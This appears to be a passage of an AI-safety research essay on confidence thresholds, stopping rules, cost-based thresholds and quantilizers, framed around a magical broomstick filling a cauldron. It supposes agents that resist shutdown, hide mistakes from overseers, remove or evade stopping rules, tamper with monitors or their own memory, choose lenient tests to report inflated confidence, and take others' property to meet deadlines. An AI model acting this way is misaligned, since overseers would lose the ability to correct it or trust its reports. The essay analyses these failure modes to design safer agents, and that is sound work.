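To reach 0.9999, it would have to reduce the chance of a flaw to about 1 in 5,000.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is not especially pessimistic by human standards. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also estimate from hospital studies that 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error, even though staff try hard to get the dose right. A bug in a standard search routine for the Java programming language went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very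 large lists. We can't infer a particular AI agent's error rate from these examples, but we would need strong evidence to show that it was one in a million.

Long arguments are more likely to contain errors. Ord and colleagues discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider that needed about 30 steps to reach its conclusion. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far more than the risk it was estimating. The table applies that error rate to the broomstick, again assuming a 50% chance of a full cauldron if there is any error:

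| Steps in the argument | Chance of at least one error | Highest credence it can support |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.99985 |
| 30 | 0.3% | 0.9985 |
| 300 | 3% | 0.985 |

An agent that makes its calculations more elaborate to become surer may therefore end up with reason to be less sure. The figures depend heavily on the 50% probability of X given a flawed argument, which Ord and colleagues regard as the hardest part of the formula to estimate. If the broomstick has poured twelve buckets and would very probably have filled the cauldron even if its reasoning contained a mistake, the ceiling on its confidence is much higher.

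Ord and colleagues recommend independent arguments for the same conclusion. The broomstick could have a separately written program repeat its calculations, which would help in the same way as adding an independent camera. But it would still have to read and compare the two answers using a memory that might be faulty. They note that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed, because that would take a further argument. The remaining doubt shrinks only if the broomstick's own memory and logic become more reliable.

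This gives the agent a reason to repair or replace parts of itself if doing so is less risky than leaving the fault alone. It should not fix a 1 in 1,000 flaw with a rewrite that has a 1 in 100 chance of introducing a new one. The agent would also have to judge the rewrite using the same reasoning it doubts.

An agent can have an incentive to change itself or its beliefs whether the threshold is in its stopping rule, its plan-acceptance rule or its goal. A maximiser that hasn't reached its stopping threshold has reason to improve its mind if that would raise the chance of a full cauldron. An agent with a plan-acceptance rule has the same reason if its threshold is too high for its present mind to meet. An agent with a credence goal could instead make itself less aware of its faults. If it deleted its estimate that its reasoning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, its credence would rise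 from 0.9995 to 0.999999 without any water being added to the cauldron.

### Removing the stopping rule

A stopping rule conflicts with the goal of the maximiser it is meant to halt. If the broomstick stops at 95% credence that the cauldron is full when it could have reached 99.99%, the rule lowers its expected utility by 0.0499. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the same conflict when designers add a shutdown function to a program that searches for ways to make paperclips. If the program can modify itself and correctly predicts that being shut down would mean fewer paperclips, it will favour removing the function.

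Whether an agent tries to remove or avoid a threshold depends on whether it knows about the threshold and can rewrite itself. A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* (2013), another LessWrong post, considered an AI whose main loop contains the line "if P(G) > p then terminate", where G is its goal. The commenter thought the line would work in an AI that can't improve itself and doesn't know the line is there. An AI that knows about the line but can't rewrite it might carry on as normal until it takes effect, or might look for ways around it. An AI that rewrites itself and understands that maximising is the best way to reach its goals probably wouldn't keep the line.

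Raising a stopping threshold weakens the agent's motive to remove the stopping rule, even though it gives the agent longer to pursue extra resources before it halts. When the rule takes effect at a credence of p, the agent can gain at most 1 − p by removing it, which is 0.05 at a threshold of 0.95 but only 0.0001 at 0.9999. If the broomstick ran a 1 in 1,000 risk of ruining the job by tampering with its own code, it would have reason to tamper at the lower threshold but not at the higher one.

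The broomstick may not need to change its code to get around the stopping rule. Suppose its credence is 0.94, and another bucket would raise it to 0.96 and trigger the rule. Diverting the stream would raise it to 0.9999 before the rule could act. A maximiser that knows it is about to be halted therefore has reason to make its last action drastic. It could also build a second broomstick without a stopping rule, because its own rule applies only to itself. Extending the rule to successors is difficult. Another commenter on the termination puzzle pointed out that a rule to stop every machine the agent had programmed, even indirectly, might also cover people, since the agent would have influenced them merely by existing in the same universe.

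Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *Corrigibility* (2015) against penalising the agent for disabling the rule or building successors without it. (An agent is corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down.) A penalty leaves the original motive in place, so the agent still has reason to look for a way round the rule that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding a penalty to trying to fix a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

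They look instead for a utility function that would make the agent approve of its own shutdown. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent gets its ordinary score if nobody presses the button, and a fixed payoff for shutting down if somebody does. They prove that the agent may try to prevent the press if this payoff is too low, and to cause it if the payoff is too high.

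Suppose the agent ordinarily scores 1, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. The agent can prevent this by hiding its mistakes, which lowers its score by 0.1. If it scores 0.5 when shut down, it averages 0.75 without trying to influence the programmers and gets 0.9 by hiding its mistakes, so it hides them. If it scores 2 when shut down, it averages 1.5 without trying to influence them but gets 2 by provoking them into pressing the button. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might do deliberate harm to get itself shut down.

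In this simple model, a shutdown payoff equal to the best available ordinary score removes both incentives. Armstrong proposed a more general version that calculates the payoff as it goes, adding a bonus to make shutdown as attractive as carrying on. But according to Arbital, if the agent sabotages its own shutdown function, the bonus grows to make up for the damage, so the agent loses nothing by the sabotage. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five of their requirements, including that successors should also obey shutdown commands.

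The same difficulty arises if a designer replaces the button with a rule that halts the broomstick when its own credence reaches 0.95. If the payoff for halting is too low, the broomstick has reason to keep the monitored credence below 0.95, perhaps by tampering with the monitor. If the payoff is too high, it has reason to raise the monitored credence to 0.95 by any means, as it would if its goal were to reach that credence.

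Some simpler learning systems may never acquire a motive to resist interruption. Arbital summarises work by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Q-learning, a standard method, values each situation as if the best action will always follow, so interruptions don't teach the program to avoid the situations where they happen. SARSA, another standard method, learns from what actually followed, so it may learn to avoid those situations unless designers adjust it. Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the programs could not modify themselves, so their result doesn't cover an agent that can edit its own code.

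### Gaming its own credence

A broomstick with a credence goal has no reason to remove its threshold, because its goal is to reach that threshold. But it may reach a credence of 0.95 without filling the cauldron, or avoid finding out that the cauldron is no longer full.

Suppose the broomstick's credence that the cauldron is full has to be at least 0.95 at 1pm, and at 12:45 it is 0.96. Looking at the cauldron would probably raise it to 0.99, but has about a 4% chance of lowering it to 0.20. If the broomstick covers its camera instead, its credence stays at 0.96 and it meets its goal. A broomstick whose goal was a full cauldron would look, because it could then add any missing water. The discussion under Armstrong's 2011 post raises the same problem for a satisficer whose expected utility must never fall below its target. Once it reaches the target, it will "blind itself or turn itself off"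 so that no new information can arrive.

An agent below the threshold wants only evidence that might take it past the threshold. In the discussion of his 2017 post, Armstrong calls this "playing the variance". He imagines an agent that wants its credence in some claim to be between 0.4 and 0.6, and a video that would settle whether the claim is true. The agent shouldn't watch the video if its credence is already in that range. If its credence is 0.3, it might do better to have an idiot watch the video and give it a vague account.

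There is a limit to what an agent can achieve this way, because its present credence must equal the average of the credences it might have after seeing honest evidence. Let q be its present credence, p its threshold, and r the chance that the evidence takes it to p or higher. Its credence is at least p in those cases and at least 0 in the others, so

q ≥ r × p + (1 − r) × 0, and therefore r ≤ q/p

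An agent at 0.90 that needs 0.95 can therefore have at most a 0.90/0.95 = 0.947 chance of getting there by honest evidence, however many tests it runs and in whatever order. (Doing more work is different, because another bucket changes the cauldron itself.)

To get the full 94.7%, it has to choose the right test. Suppose that all the available tests pass every full cauldron, but that they miss different shares of the shortfalls:

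| Shortfalls the test misses | Credence after a pass | Chance of reaching 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 90% |
| 20% | 0.978 | 92% |
| 47.4% | 0.95 | 94.7% |
| 60% | 0.9375 | 0% |

The best test for this agent misses nearly half the shortfalls. It is just strict enough that a pass raises the agent's credence to 0.95, and a more accurate test would only make the agent more likely to fail. An agent that wanted a full cauldron and could refill it would choose the perfect test. An owner who saw only that the agent had tested its work and honestly reported 95% credence wouldn't know that it had picked the test because it was lenient.

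An agent can get around the limit by tampering with itself. Pointing the camera at a picture of a full cauldron won't fool the broomstick if it remembers doing so, but it could erase the memory, change how it weighs evidence, or write 0.95 where its credence is stored. One of Armstrong's commenters suggested that an agent might convince itself that a biased news source was reliable and then read the news. Armstrong replied that the agent has to decide to bias itself while it is still unbiased, so it can't expect to gain. He is right if the agent judges its plans by what it now believes about the world. But a credence goal depends on what the agent's memory will contain later, and the agent can be confident that editing its memory will change that number, even though the edit is no evidence about the water.

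If the tampering is sure to work, it raises the agent's chance of meeting its goal from at most q/p to 1. At a credence q of 0.90 and a threshold p of 0.95, the gain over the best honest test is only about 0.05, so a small risk of damage could outweigh it. At a credence of 0.30, the best honest test succeeds at most 31.6% of the time, so the gain is about 0.68. An agent that can do no more work on the cauldron therefore has the strongest motive to deceive itself when it has probably failed.

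A commenter on the termination puzzle warned that putting the threshold in the utility function makes an agent vulnerable to wireheading, which means manipulating its measure of success instead of doing what the measure was supposed to track. Caring about its own credence can also conflict with the agent's need for accurate beliefs. Designers might forbid the agent to edit its memory or cover its camera, but Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties applies here too, because the agent would still benefit from any trick the designers hadn't thought of.

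### Must the agent be certain that it is certain?

*A Little Puzzle about Termination* begins with Bostrom's machine that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. Suppose its designers tell it to achieve its goal with probability p, for some p below 1. It seems the machine still couldn't stop, because it could never be fully certain that its confidence had reached p. If it needed only confidence p that this was so, the same doubt would arise about that confidence, and so on without end.

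The post's solution is that the agent only has to *be* p-certain to halt; it doesn't have to *know* that it is. If its program compares its credence with p and halts when the credence is high enough, the agent will halt whether or not it has any opinion about its own credence. A thermostat likewise switches off the heating when its thermometer reads 20°C, without checking that the reading is correct.

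The solution works for a stopping rule and for a plan-acceptance rule, which compares a plan's estimated chance of success with p. The comparison could go wrong, for example if a memory fault turned 0.59 into 0.95, and the agent would then stop too early. But the agent can stop without first checking for such an error.

A maximiser whose goal is for its credence to reach p may still keep checking, because it can doubt whether its credence has reached p just as it can doubt whether the cauldron is full. If its credence seems to be 0.96, which is above p, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has misread its memory, the chance that it has met its goal is about 0.999, and it may gain by checking its memory again. This is Bostrom's problem again, except that the agent doubts its own credence instead of the number of paperclips. One commenter suggested programming the agent to treat any inspection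 of its own credence as completely accurate, but thought this would be hard to keep stable in an agent that improves itself. A stopping rule would also end the repeated checking. It could halt the agent once it was, say, 99% sure that its credence had reached p, without requiring it to be certain of that 99%.

Another commenter suggested that an agent might hold a range of probabilities instead of one number. A single threshold can still apply to the average. If the broomstick thinks the evidence is equally likely to support a credence of 0.94 or 0.98, its credence that the cauldron is full is 0.96. That passes a threshold of 0.95, even though one of the two figures is below it. A designer who wanted more caution could require most of the range to be above 0.95, as the commenter proposed. The broomstick would then need more evidence before it stopped, but it wouldn't need to be certain that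 it had enough.

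## Where should the threshold be set, and can costs or deadlines set it?

The thresholds of 0.95 and 0.9999 in the earlier examples were arbitrary. A designer who wants a reason to prefer one of them can start from what a mistake would cost and what it would cost to catch it. Suppose the broomstick has a credence of p that the cauldron is full, and that its designer knows three costs, all in the same units:

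- L is the cost of declaring the cauldron full when it is not.
- c is the cost of a check that is never wrong.
- r is the cost of a repair, which always works, after the check finds a shortfall.

The expected costs of stopping and of checking are then

Stop now: (1 − p) × L
Check, and repair if necessary: c + (1 − p) × r

Checking is cheaper when (1 − p)(L − r) is greater than c, so the broomstick should stop once its credence reaches

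p* = 1 − c/(L − r)

If L is 100, r is 10 and c is 1, p* is 1 − 1/90, or 0.989. At a credence of 0.95, stopping has an expected cost of 5 and checking only 1.5, so the broomstick should check. At 0.995, stopping costs 0.5 and checking 1.05, so it should stop. Other costs give other thresholds:

| Change from the original costs | L | r | c | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.989 |
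| A false declaration costs ten times as much | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.9990 |
| A check costs a tenth as much | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9989 |
| A check costs ten times as much | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.889 |
| A repair costs almost as much as a false declaration | 100 | 90 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Checks are free | 100 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The expensive repair lowers the threshold because there is less point in discovering a failure that the broomstick can hardly afford to fix.

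A designer who picks a threshold without doing this calculation is still choosing a ratio of L − r to c. A threshold of 0.95 is right if L − r is 20 times c, and 0.9999 is right if it is 10,000 times c. Someone who chose 0.9999 for a cauldron because it sounded safe would be treating an underfilled cauldron as about 10,000 times as bad as the trouble of checking it.

The broomstick could also pour another bucket without looking. At the original costs, this makes sense only if its credence is below 0.1, because it has then almost certainly failed and checking would be a waste. If a bucket cost just 0.5, less than a look, the broomstick should never look. It should keep pouring until its credence reached 0.995, where the expected loss from stopping equals the cost of a bucket.

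Real tests miss some shortfalls, which makes them less valuable and lowers the threshold. If a test catches a share s of shortfalls and never raises a false alarm, p* becomes 1 − c/(s(L − r)). For a test that catches 90% of them, that is 0.988 instead of 0.989. If misses are independent, an agent that starts with even odds and can repeat the test would stop after two passes. It would stop after four if each test cost 0.01, and after six if each cost 0.0001. Endless checking therefore returns only when the cost is exactly zero. As the cost per test falls towards zero, the agent runs more tests, but their total cost still falls.

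### The price of error

The philosopher Richard Rudner made a similar argument about science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No scientific hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that this decision depends on "how serious a mistake would be". We should be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists had required before the first atomic explosion, and why they thought it was high enough.

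Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*, connects the name with a phrase of Carl Hempel's. Rudner credited the substance of the argument to several earlier writers, including Wald, whose sequential test also begins with someone choosing which error rates to tolerate. Rudner also quoted a statistics textbook's statement that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels, such as 5%, which had become established without any rigid theoretical justification. A confidence threshold of 0.95 has no such justification either.

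Rudner's examples vary how much harm a mistake would do but not how much would be lost by avoiding it, which matters just as much in the formula. A test that used up half of a scarce drug would justify a lower threshold than a test that needed a single drop, even though the drug would be equally dangerous in both cases.

Some of Rudner's opponents replied that scientists need only work out how probable a hypothesis is, and can let others decide whether that is probable enough. Rudner answered that this only moves the problem, because reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p. Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, took the opponents' side. He thought it was not a scientist's business to accept any hypothesis, including one about probabilities, though he considered Rudner's answer one of the most serious difficulties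 for his view. An agent can act on a credence without first accepting any claim about it.

Jeffrey's positive argument uses the example of a batch of polio vaccine. The hypothesis that the batch is free of active virus does not specify who will receive it, and the same probability might justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children. Suppose, with invented numbers, that using a bad batch is 100,000 times as bad as running another test if the batch goes to children, and 20 times as bad if it goes to monkeys. With no repair cost, the thresholds are 0.99999 and 0.95. A credence of 0.99 meets the vet's threshold but not the doctor's, so neither "safe" nor "not safe" is the right verdict for both. Jeffrey points out that applying the strictest threshold to everyone does not help, because it is wrong for all the less demanding uses. He would have the scientist give both of them the probability.

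An AI agent could do the same by telling Mickey that the cauldron is full with probability 0.97 and letting him decide whether to look. This would work well if Mickey were at home and the agent's probabilities were calibrated. It would not settle what an agent working alone should do, because that agent must either continue or stop. The agent may also face several decisions that depend on whether the job is done, and they need not share a threshold. A credence of 0.97 could be enough for the broomstick to start sweeping the floor but not enough for it to dismantle the only pump.

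A designer who has no idea what probabilities to use could choose the action whose worst result is least bad, which is Wald's minimax criterion applied to a single choice. With the original costs, the worst result is 100 for stopping and 11 for checking, so the broomstick would run a perfect check however sure it already was. Jeffrey thought the criterion was "an unprofitable extreme of caution" as a general rule, although he allowed that some decisions might call for it.

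### Could costs replace the threshold?

A designer who can state L, r and c may not need to specify p*. An agent whose utility function counts these costs will stop at the right point just by maximising that function. Bostrom's paperclip agent keeps testing only because it has "no relevant cost".

Comparing costs directly also avoids setting a threshold that can't be reached. For example, if each reading costs 0.01, the formula for a perfect check gives a threshold of 0.99989. The camera that catches 90% of shortfalls but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck on "full" can never reach that threshold. A broomstick that compared the value of the next reading with its cost would stop after four readings. By then its credence would be 0.9989, and most of its remaining doubt would be about whether the camera was stuck, which a fifth reading could not resolve. It would use a second, independent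 instrument only if doing so cost less than about 0.1.

All this depends on what the agent treats as a cost, which Gallow defines as "something you don't want." Like Thorstad, he distinguishes between what would help an agent and what it has good reason to pursue, and the second also depends on costs. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway.

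Bostrom gives a reason to expect the gap between the two to close as technology improves. Once somebody can build a spacecraft that copies itself, one successful launch would be enough to obtain the resources of a large part of the universe. He argues that even an agent that cared only about a small region, such as its home planet, could then find expansion worthwhile, since it could use the surplus to calculate better plans and build stronger defences. This could continue indefinitely despite steeply declining returns, because each further addition would take less and less effort. He allows that more resources may not be worth the investment for an agent that has no easy way to acquire or use them, or for one that faces rivals of similar power.

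Gallow objects that the argument that costs fall with intelligence relies on unstated assumptions about what a superintelligent agent wants. If we know nothing about its desires, we cannot know that it would consider any cost small. This seems right for an agent that dislikes using energy or disturbing people, since no technology would make it mind those things less. The objection is less persuasive about opportunity costs, which depend on what else the agent could do with its resources. An agent that cares only about one cauldron soon runs out of other uses for them, so Bostrom's forecast is better for that agent.

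Even so, a broomstick with 0.99 credence and the original values of L and r gains at most 0.9 units from removing all its doubt, so it would not buy a spacecraft at any realistic price. With only one cauldron to fill, it would also have little reason to invest in cheaper checks. At a credence of 0.95, cutting the price of a check from 1 to 0.01 saves 0.99 units on a single cauldron, but 990,000 units over a million cauldrons, which might justify building a large factory.

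### Impatience and other work

Discounting means giving less weight to outcomes the further they lie in the future. It mostly does not make an agent less inclined to check. Say the broomstick counts everything 10% less for each hour of delay. A check five hours from now then gets 59% of its full weight, but so does the loss it would prevent, so p* stays at 0.989. Bostrom uses the same reasoning to argue that exponential discounting would not halt an expanding agent, because the agent would discount the resources spent on launching a probe in the far future by the same factor as whatever the probe would gain.

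Discounting changes the threshold when costs and benefits come at different times. If the broomstick bears the cost of a check now, but the loss or repair would come ten hours later, those later amounts count for only 35% and the threshold, p*, falls to 0.968. Bostrom accepts that a very high discount rate would discourage investment for a similar reason. The effect reverses when the benefit comes first. If the broomstick could check now and bear the cost in ten hours, the threshold would rise to 0.996. An impatient agent might therefore be *more* willing to run up debts or do damage whose consequences arrive later.

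Having other tasks to do gives an agent a more ordinary reason to stop checking. If the broomstick can't sweep during an hour spent looking at the cauldron, the value of that hour's sweeping is part of c. This is one reason most people stop checking the front door. It works as long as the two tasks compete for something scarce. An agent that can run a second copy of itself can sweep and look at the same time, so the sweeping no longer gives it a reason to stop looking.

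A finite list of tasks also comes to an end. A broomstick with ten tasks would leave the cauldron to start the next one, but after finishing all ten it would still be unsure of the results and have nothing to do but recheck them. The designer could prevent this by adding a task that never ends, such as making as many cups of tea as possible. The broomstick would then always have something better to do than check the cauldron again. But it would also always have a use for more resources, which is the problem that a limited goal was meant to avoid.

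### Fetching the milk

Gallow gives an example of a goal for which hoarding resources would be irrational. Suppose an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no need to enhance its own mind, develop technology or take your atoms for other purposes, and doing any of these first would only delay the milk.

Here the threshold can be calculated from the time a check takes and the time a mistake would waste. Suppose the agent can read the label in the shop in five seconds, swapping cartons there takes no time, and bringing home the wrong carton would mean another trip of 20 minutes. Reading the label is then worthwhile as long as the chance of a mistake is above 5/1,200, so the agent should go straight to the till once its credence that it has the right carton reaches about 0.996.

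Once the agent has apparently delivered the milk, however, checking can no longer delay a successful delivery. If the delivery failed, perhaps because the carton holds cream or the agent went to the wrong house, the sooner the agent finds out the better. So it has a reason to check and nothing to lose, and p* rises to 1. An agent with this goal would deliver the milk promptly and could then use any amount of resources to make sure that it had. Gallow introduced the case to show that some desires do not favour acquiring resources *before* the delivery, but it does not show that the agent would stop afterwards.

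"As soon as possible" also rules out only slow means. It would allow taking a stranger's car left running outside, because that would get the milk to you faster.

A fixed time limit works differently because checking has no value once the time is up. If the goal is to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes, then after ten minutes the agent has either succeeded or failed, and it can no longer fix a failure that a check reveals. This only makes the agent indifferent between checking and stopping, so a designer should add a small penalty for activity to make sure that it stops.

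That small cost also helps stop the agent once its clock shows that the deadline has passed, because the agent can doubt the time as well as the delivery. Suppose it has a credence of 0.99 that it delivered the milk, and there is independently a 1 in 1,000 chance that its clock is fast and the deadline has not passed. Checking and correcting any mistake could then raise its chance of success by up to 0.00001. That gain is enough to keep the agent working if there are no costs, but even a modest price on electricity outweighs it.

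A deadline limits how long an agent can work on its goal, but not how hard it tries. Mickey's order has had a deadline since the beginning, and the broomstick could still flood the workshop well before 1pm. Within the ten minutes, a capable agent might hire a dozen couriers or interfere with the traffic lights. It would also have no reason to avoid leaving a mess for later, unless its goal covered that too.

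Tight deadlines can even make an agent behave worse. Consider an agent that could borrow the neighbour's bicycle, which means spending four minutes finding the neighbour, or simply take it:

| Time allowed | Chance of success if it asks | Chance of success if it takes the bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 1 hour | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The agent loses nothing by asking if it has an hour to spare, but if it has ten minutes, asking lowers its chance of success by 7 percentage points, and a maximiser with no other concerns takes the bicycle without asking. The figures are invented, but asking permission, warning people and waiting for approval all take time, so they reduce the chance of success more when the deadline is shorter. A designer who shortens the deadline to prevent endless checking should not assume that the agent will act more gently in the meantime.

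### Tasks that repeat

Some tasks have a series of deadlines, such as making exactly ten million paperclips *every year*. An agent with such a task could have a reason not to seize the world's resources to recount its paperclips, because people might shut it down in response, and it would then miss every later year's target as well.

The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose each failed year costs 100 units, a repair costs 10 as before, and the agent is 99.99% sure of this year's count. A perfect recount is then worth at most 0.009 units. Suppose also that a recount on an enormous scale has a one in a million chance of destroying everything the agent has made or will make. If the agent has only this year's paperclips to lose, the expected loss from that risk is 0.0001 units, so the recount is worthwhile. If it has 1,000 years of production ahead of it, the expected loss is 0.1 units, over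 ten times what the recount is worth.

But a long future also makes some resources more valuable. A stronger vault that takes 5 units to build and prevents one failure in 1,000 saves 0.1 units a year. An agent with one year's production to protect would not build it, but one with 1,000 years ahead would save 100 units. The second agent would have similar reasons to secure its supplies and power, and to prevent anyone from switching it off. A commenter on the LessWrong post *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* says that agents' subgoals converge as the horizon of their goals goes to infinity. A repeated task with no end date has an infinite horizon, even if each year's target is modest.

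Fear of human resistance is also an unreliable way to secure good behaviour, because it deters the agent only as long as people could win. An agent that found a safe way to remove the threat could recount as much as it liked and would no longer have to worry about next year. So repeating the task discourages the agent from checking one year's work recklessly, but also encourages it to secure its position for all the other years. A single task with a fixed deadline seems safer, if the agent cannot do much harm before the deadline.

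### Who sets the prices?

A cost affects an agent's threshold only if the agent counts it. With the original costs, each check cost the broomstick 1 unit and its threshold was 0.989. Suppose each check also does 9 units of harm to other people, perhaps because the broomstick drains the village pond to see the bottom of the cauldron's supply pipe. The full cost of a check is then 10 units, and the right threshold is 1 − 10/90, or 0.889. A broomstick that ignores the harm still uses 0.989. At a credence of 0.95, it checks because it expects to gain 3.5 units, although the expected result for its owner and the village together is a loss of 5.5 units.

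Economists call costs like these externalities, and a common remedy is to charge whoever causes them. Ignoring harm to others can also make the threshold too low. If a low cauldron would do another 900 units of harm to people the broomstick ignores, L should be 1,000 and the threshold should be 0.999, so a broomstick that stops at 0.989 stops too early. You can't tell from the threshold alone which of these mistakes a designer has made.

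The penalties do not have to be exact. If the true loss from a false declaration is 200 and the designer enters 100, the broomstick uses a threshold of 0.989 when it should use 0.995. This error adds at most about 1.1 units of expected loss, when the credence is just above the lower threshold. Leaving out a harm altogether is much more serious, particularly when the agent can do that harm on a large scale.

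Mickey knows what the water is for, but he may not care about the pond. The company that built the broomstick could build in a penalty for damaging the pond but, like Jeffrey's scientist, it does not know whether a particular customer wants the water for a bath or for putting out a fire. It would be sensible for the user to set L for the task and for the developer to set minimum penalties for harm to everyone else, which users could not lower. Penalizing side effects in general, as impact penalties try to do, also requires a way to measure them.

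If the developer counts the full 9 units of harm as a cost to the broomstick, better technology can no longer push its threshold to 1. Even if its own costs fell to zero, p* would be 1 − 9/90, or 0.9, as long as every check did that much damage. The broomstick would look for a check that did less damage. It might find one that leaves the pond alone, as the developer would hope, but it might equally find one that drains a lake missing from the developer's list of harms, or discover that it can alter the meter. An agent that cares about the recorded cost gains as much from a false reading as from a real reduction, for the same reason that an agent with a credence goal may edit its own memory.

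If checks cost nothing, the broomstick's threshold would rise to 1, but this would be harmless if every check were a glance through a window, so a low cost is not dangerous in itself. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a post about AI systems with wants their developers did not intend, makes a related point. It argues that such wants are not intrinsically dangerous if they take little to satisfy, and that the danger comes from incentives that make getting round the developers the best way to satisfy them. A second camera was worth about 0.1 units to the broomstick when its only camera might be stuck. If Mickey offers to look in the cauldron whenever the broomstick asks, and his eyes are reliable, a second camera loses most of that value, and the broomstick loses most of its reason to take the neighbour's.

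## Which designs limit effort rather than only confidence?

Penalties for specific harms restrain the broomstick only if someone has specified them, and nobody can list everything it might break while filling the cauldron. A confidence threshold does not solve this problem, because plans that pass it can still involve far too much effort or impact. In Arbital's entry on tasks, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests two further features to rule out such plans. An impact penalty would lower the agent's score for changing the world, and mild optimisation would make it try only as hard as the goal requires.

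For his book *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), the journalist Tom Chivers asked Yudkowsky whether Mickey could avoid the flood by telling the broomstick only to become 95% sure that the cauldron was full. According to one reader, Yudkowsky answered that he knew of no problem with that. Another reader thought he meant only that he saw no obvious flaw and would expect to find one after a few minutes or hours of thought.

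This second reader then pointed out a flaw. If the broomstick has to keep the probability at *exactly* 95%, it may destroy everything around the cauldron so that nothing can disturb it, and install a device that wrecks the cauldron slightly less than 5% of the time. Asking for "95% or more" removes that motive. A more careful plan-acceptance rule would also have the broomstick do nothing if doing nothing already has a 95% chance of success. The broomstick would then leave a cauldron alone once it was probably full, but it would also refuse a harmless plan that raised the chance of success from 50% to 55%.

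### Choosing as an apprentice might

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a design called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as an answer to utility functions that leave out something the operators care about. The example is an AI that tries to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. For the cauldron, a quantilizer would work like this:

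1. Start from a base distribution, which gives a probability to each possible plan. It could record how often a human apprentice with the same order would follow each one.
2. Rank the plans by expected utility, which here is the chance of a full cauldron.
3. Keep the best plans, down to the point where their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q.
4. Draw one of these plans at random, in proportion to its base probability.

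Suppose apprentices behave as follows:

| Plan | Share of apprentices | Chance of a full cauldron |
|---|---|---|
| Carry buckets until bored | 50% | 0.70 |
| Carry twelve buckets | 40% | 0.92 |
| Carry twelve buckets, look, and top up | 9.9% | 0.97 |
| Divert the stream | 0.1% | 0.9999 |

With q = 0.1, the broomstick keeps the last two plans, which together account for 10% of apprentices. The stream makes up 1% of that share, so the broomstick floods the workshop 1% of the time, whereas a maximiser would flood it every time.

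The same reasoning gives a general limit. If an apprentice follows plan a with probability base(a), the quantilizer follows it with probability base(a)/q at most. Let c(a) be the harm that the plan does, which can be zero but not negative. Then

expected harm = Σ P(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (base(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm from an apprentice

With q = 0.1, the broomstick does at most ten times as much harm on average as an apprentice would. This limit holds without anyone specifying the harm, so it covers floods, stolen cameras and accidents that no one has imagined. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The person picking will probably be fine without inspecting any particular apple.

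*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) summarises Taylor's theorems, which show that no other design with the same guarantee can do better at the task. A design that made some plan more than 1/q times as likely as an apprentice does would break the limit if all the harm lay in that plan. It must therefore keep every plan's probability to at most 1/q times its base probability, and it does best by using that allowance on the highest-ranked plans. An agent that maximises a blend of utility and resemblance to the apprentice lacks this guarantee, because it still tends to settle on one plan, which may be the harmful one.

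The designer has to choose q. Suppose a full cauldron is worth 100 units and a flood costs 1,000:

| q | Chance of a full cauldron | Chance of a flood | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the apprentices) | 0.815 | 0.1% | 80.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.930 | 0.2% | 91.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.970 | 1% | 87.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.973 | 10% | −2.7 |
| 0.001 (maximise) | 0.9999 | 100% | −900 |

Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 0.3 percentage points to the chance of a full cauldron and makes a flood ten times as likely. A designer who did not know about floods could use Carey's guarantee, which is the expected utility minus k/q, where k is the largest average unscored harm the base distribution could cause. Estimating k for apprentices should be easier than listing everything the broomstick might break, because people have long experience of apprentices.

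A quantilizer has no confidence threshold. It would keep the best tenth of plans even if they succeeded only 30% of the time, so it never has to meet a standard it cannot reach. It is also unlikely to rewrite itself as a maximiser, because apprentices hardly ever do that. Splitting the stream-diverting plan into 100 variants makes no difference, because the same 0.1% of apprentices are divided among the variants. But if apprentices who look into the cauldron forty times succeed most often, the quantilizer will favour looking forty times. It inherits the apprentices' limits on effort instead of working out what the task is worth.

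### Where the guarantee runs out

A quantilizer's protection comes entirely from its base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* includes quantilizers in its results on agents that tend to favour power under most rearrangements of their goals. The base distribution there is uniform, so it gives flooding the valley the same probability as carrying a bucket, although an apprentice would be more likely to carry a bucket.

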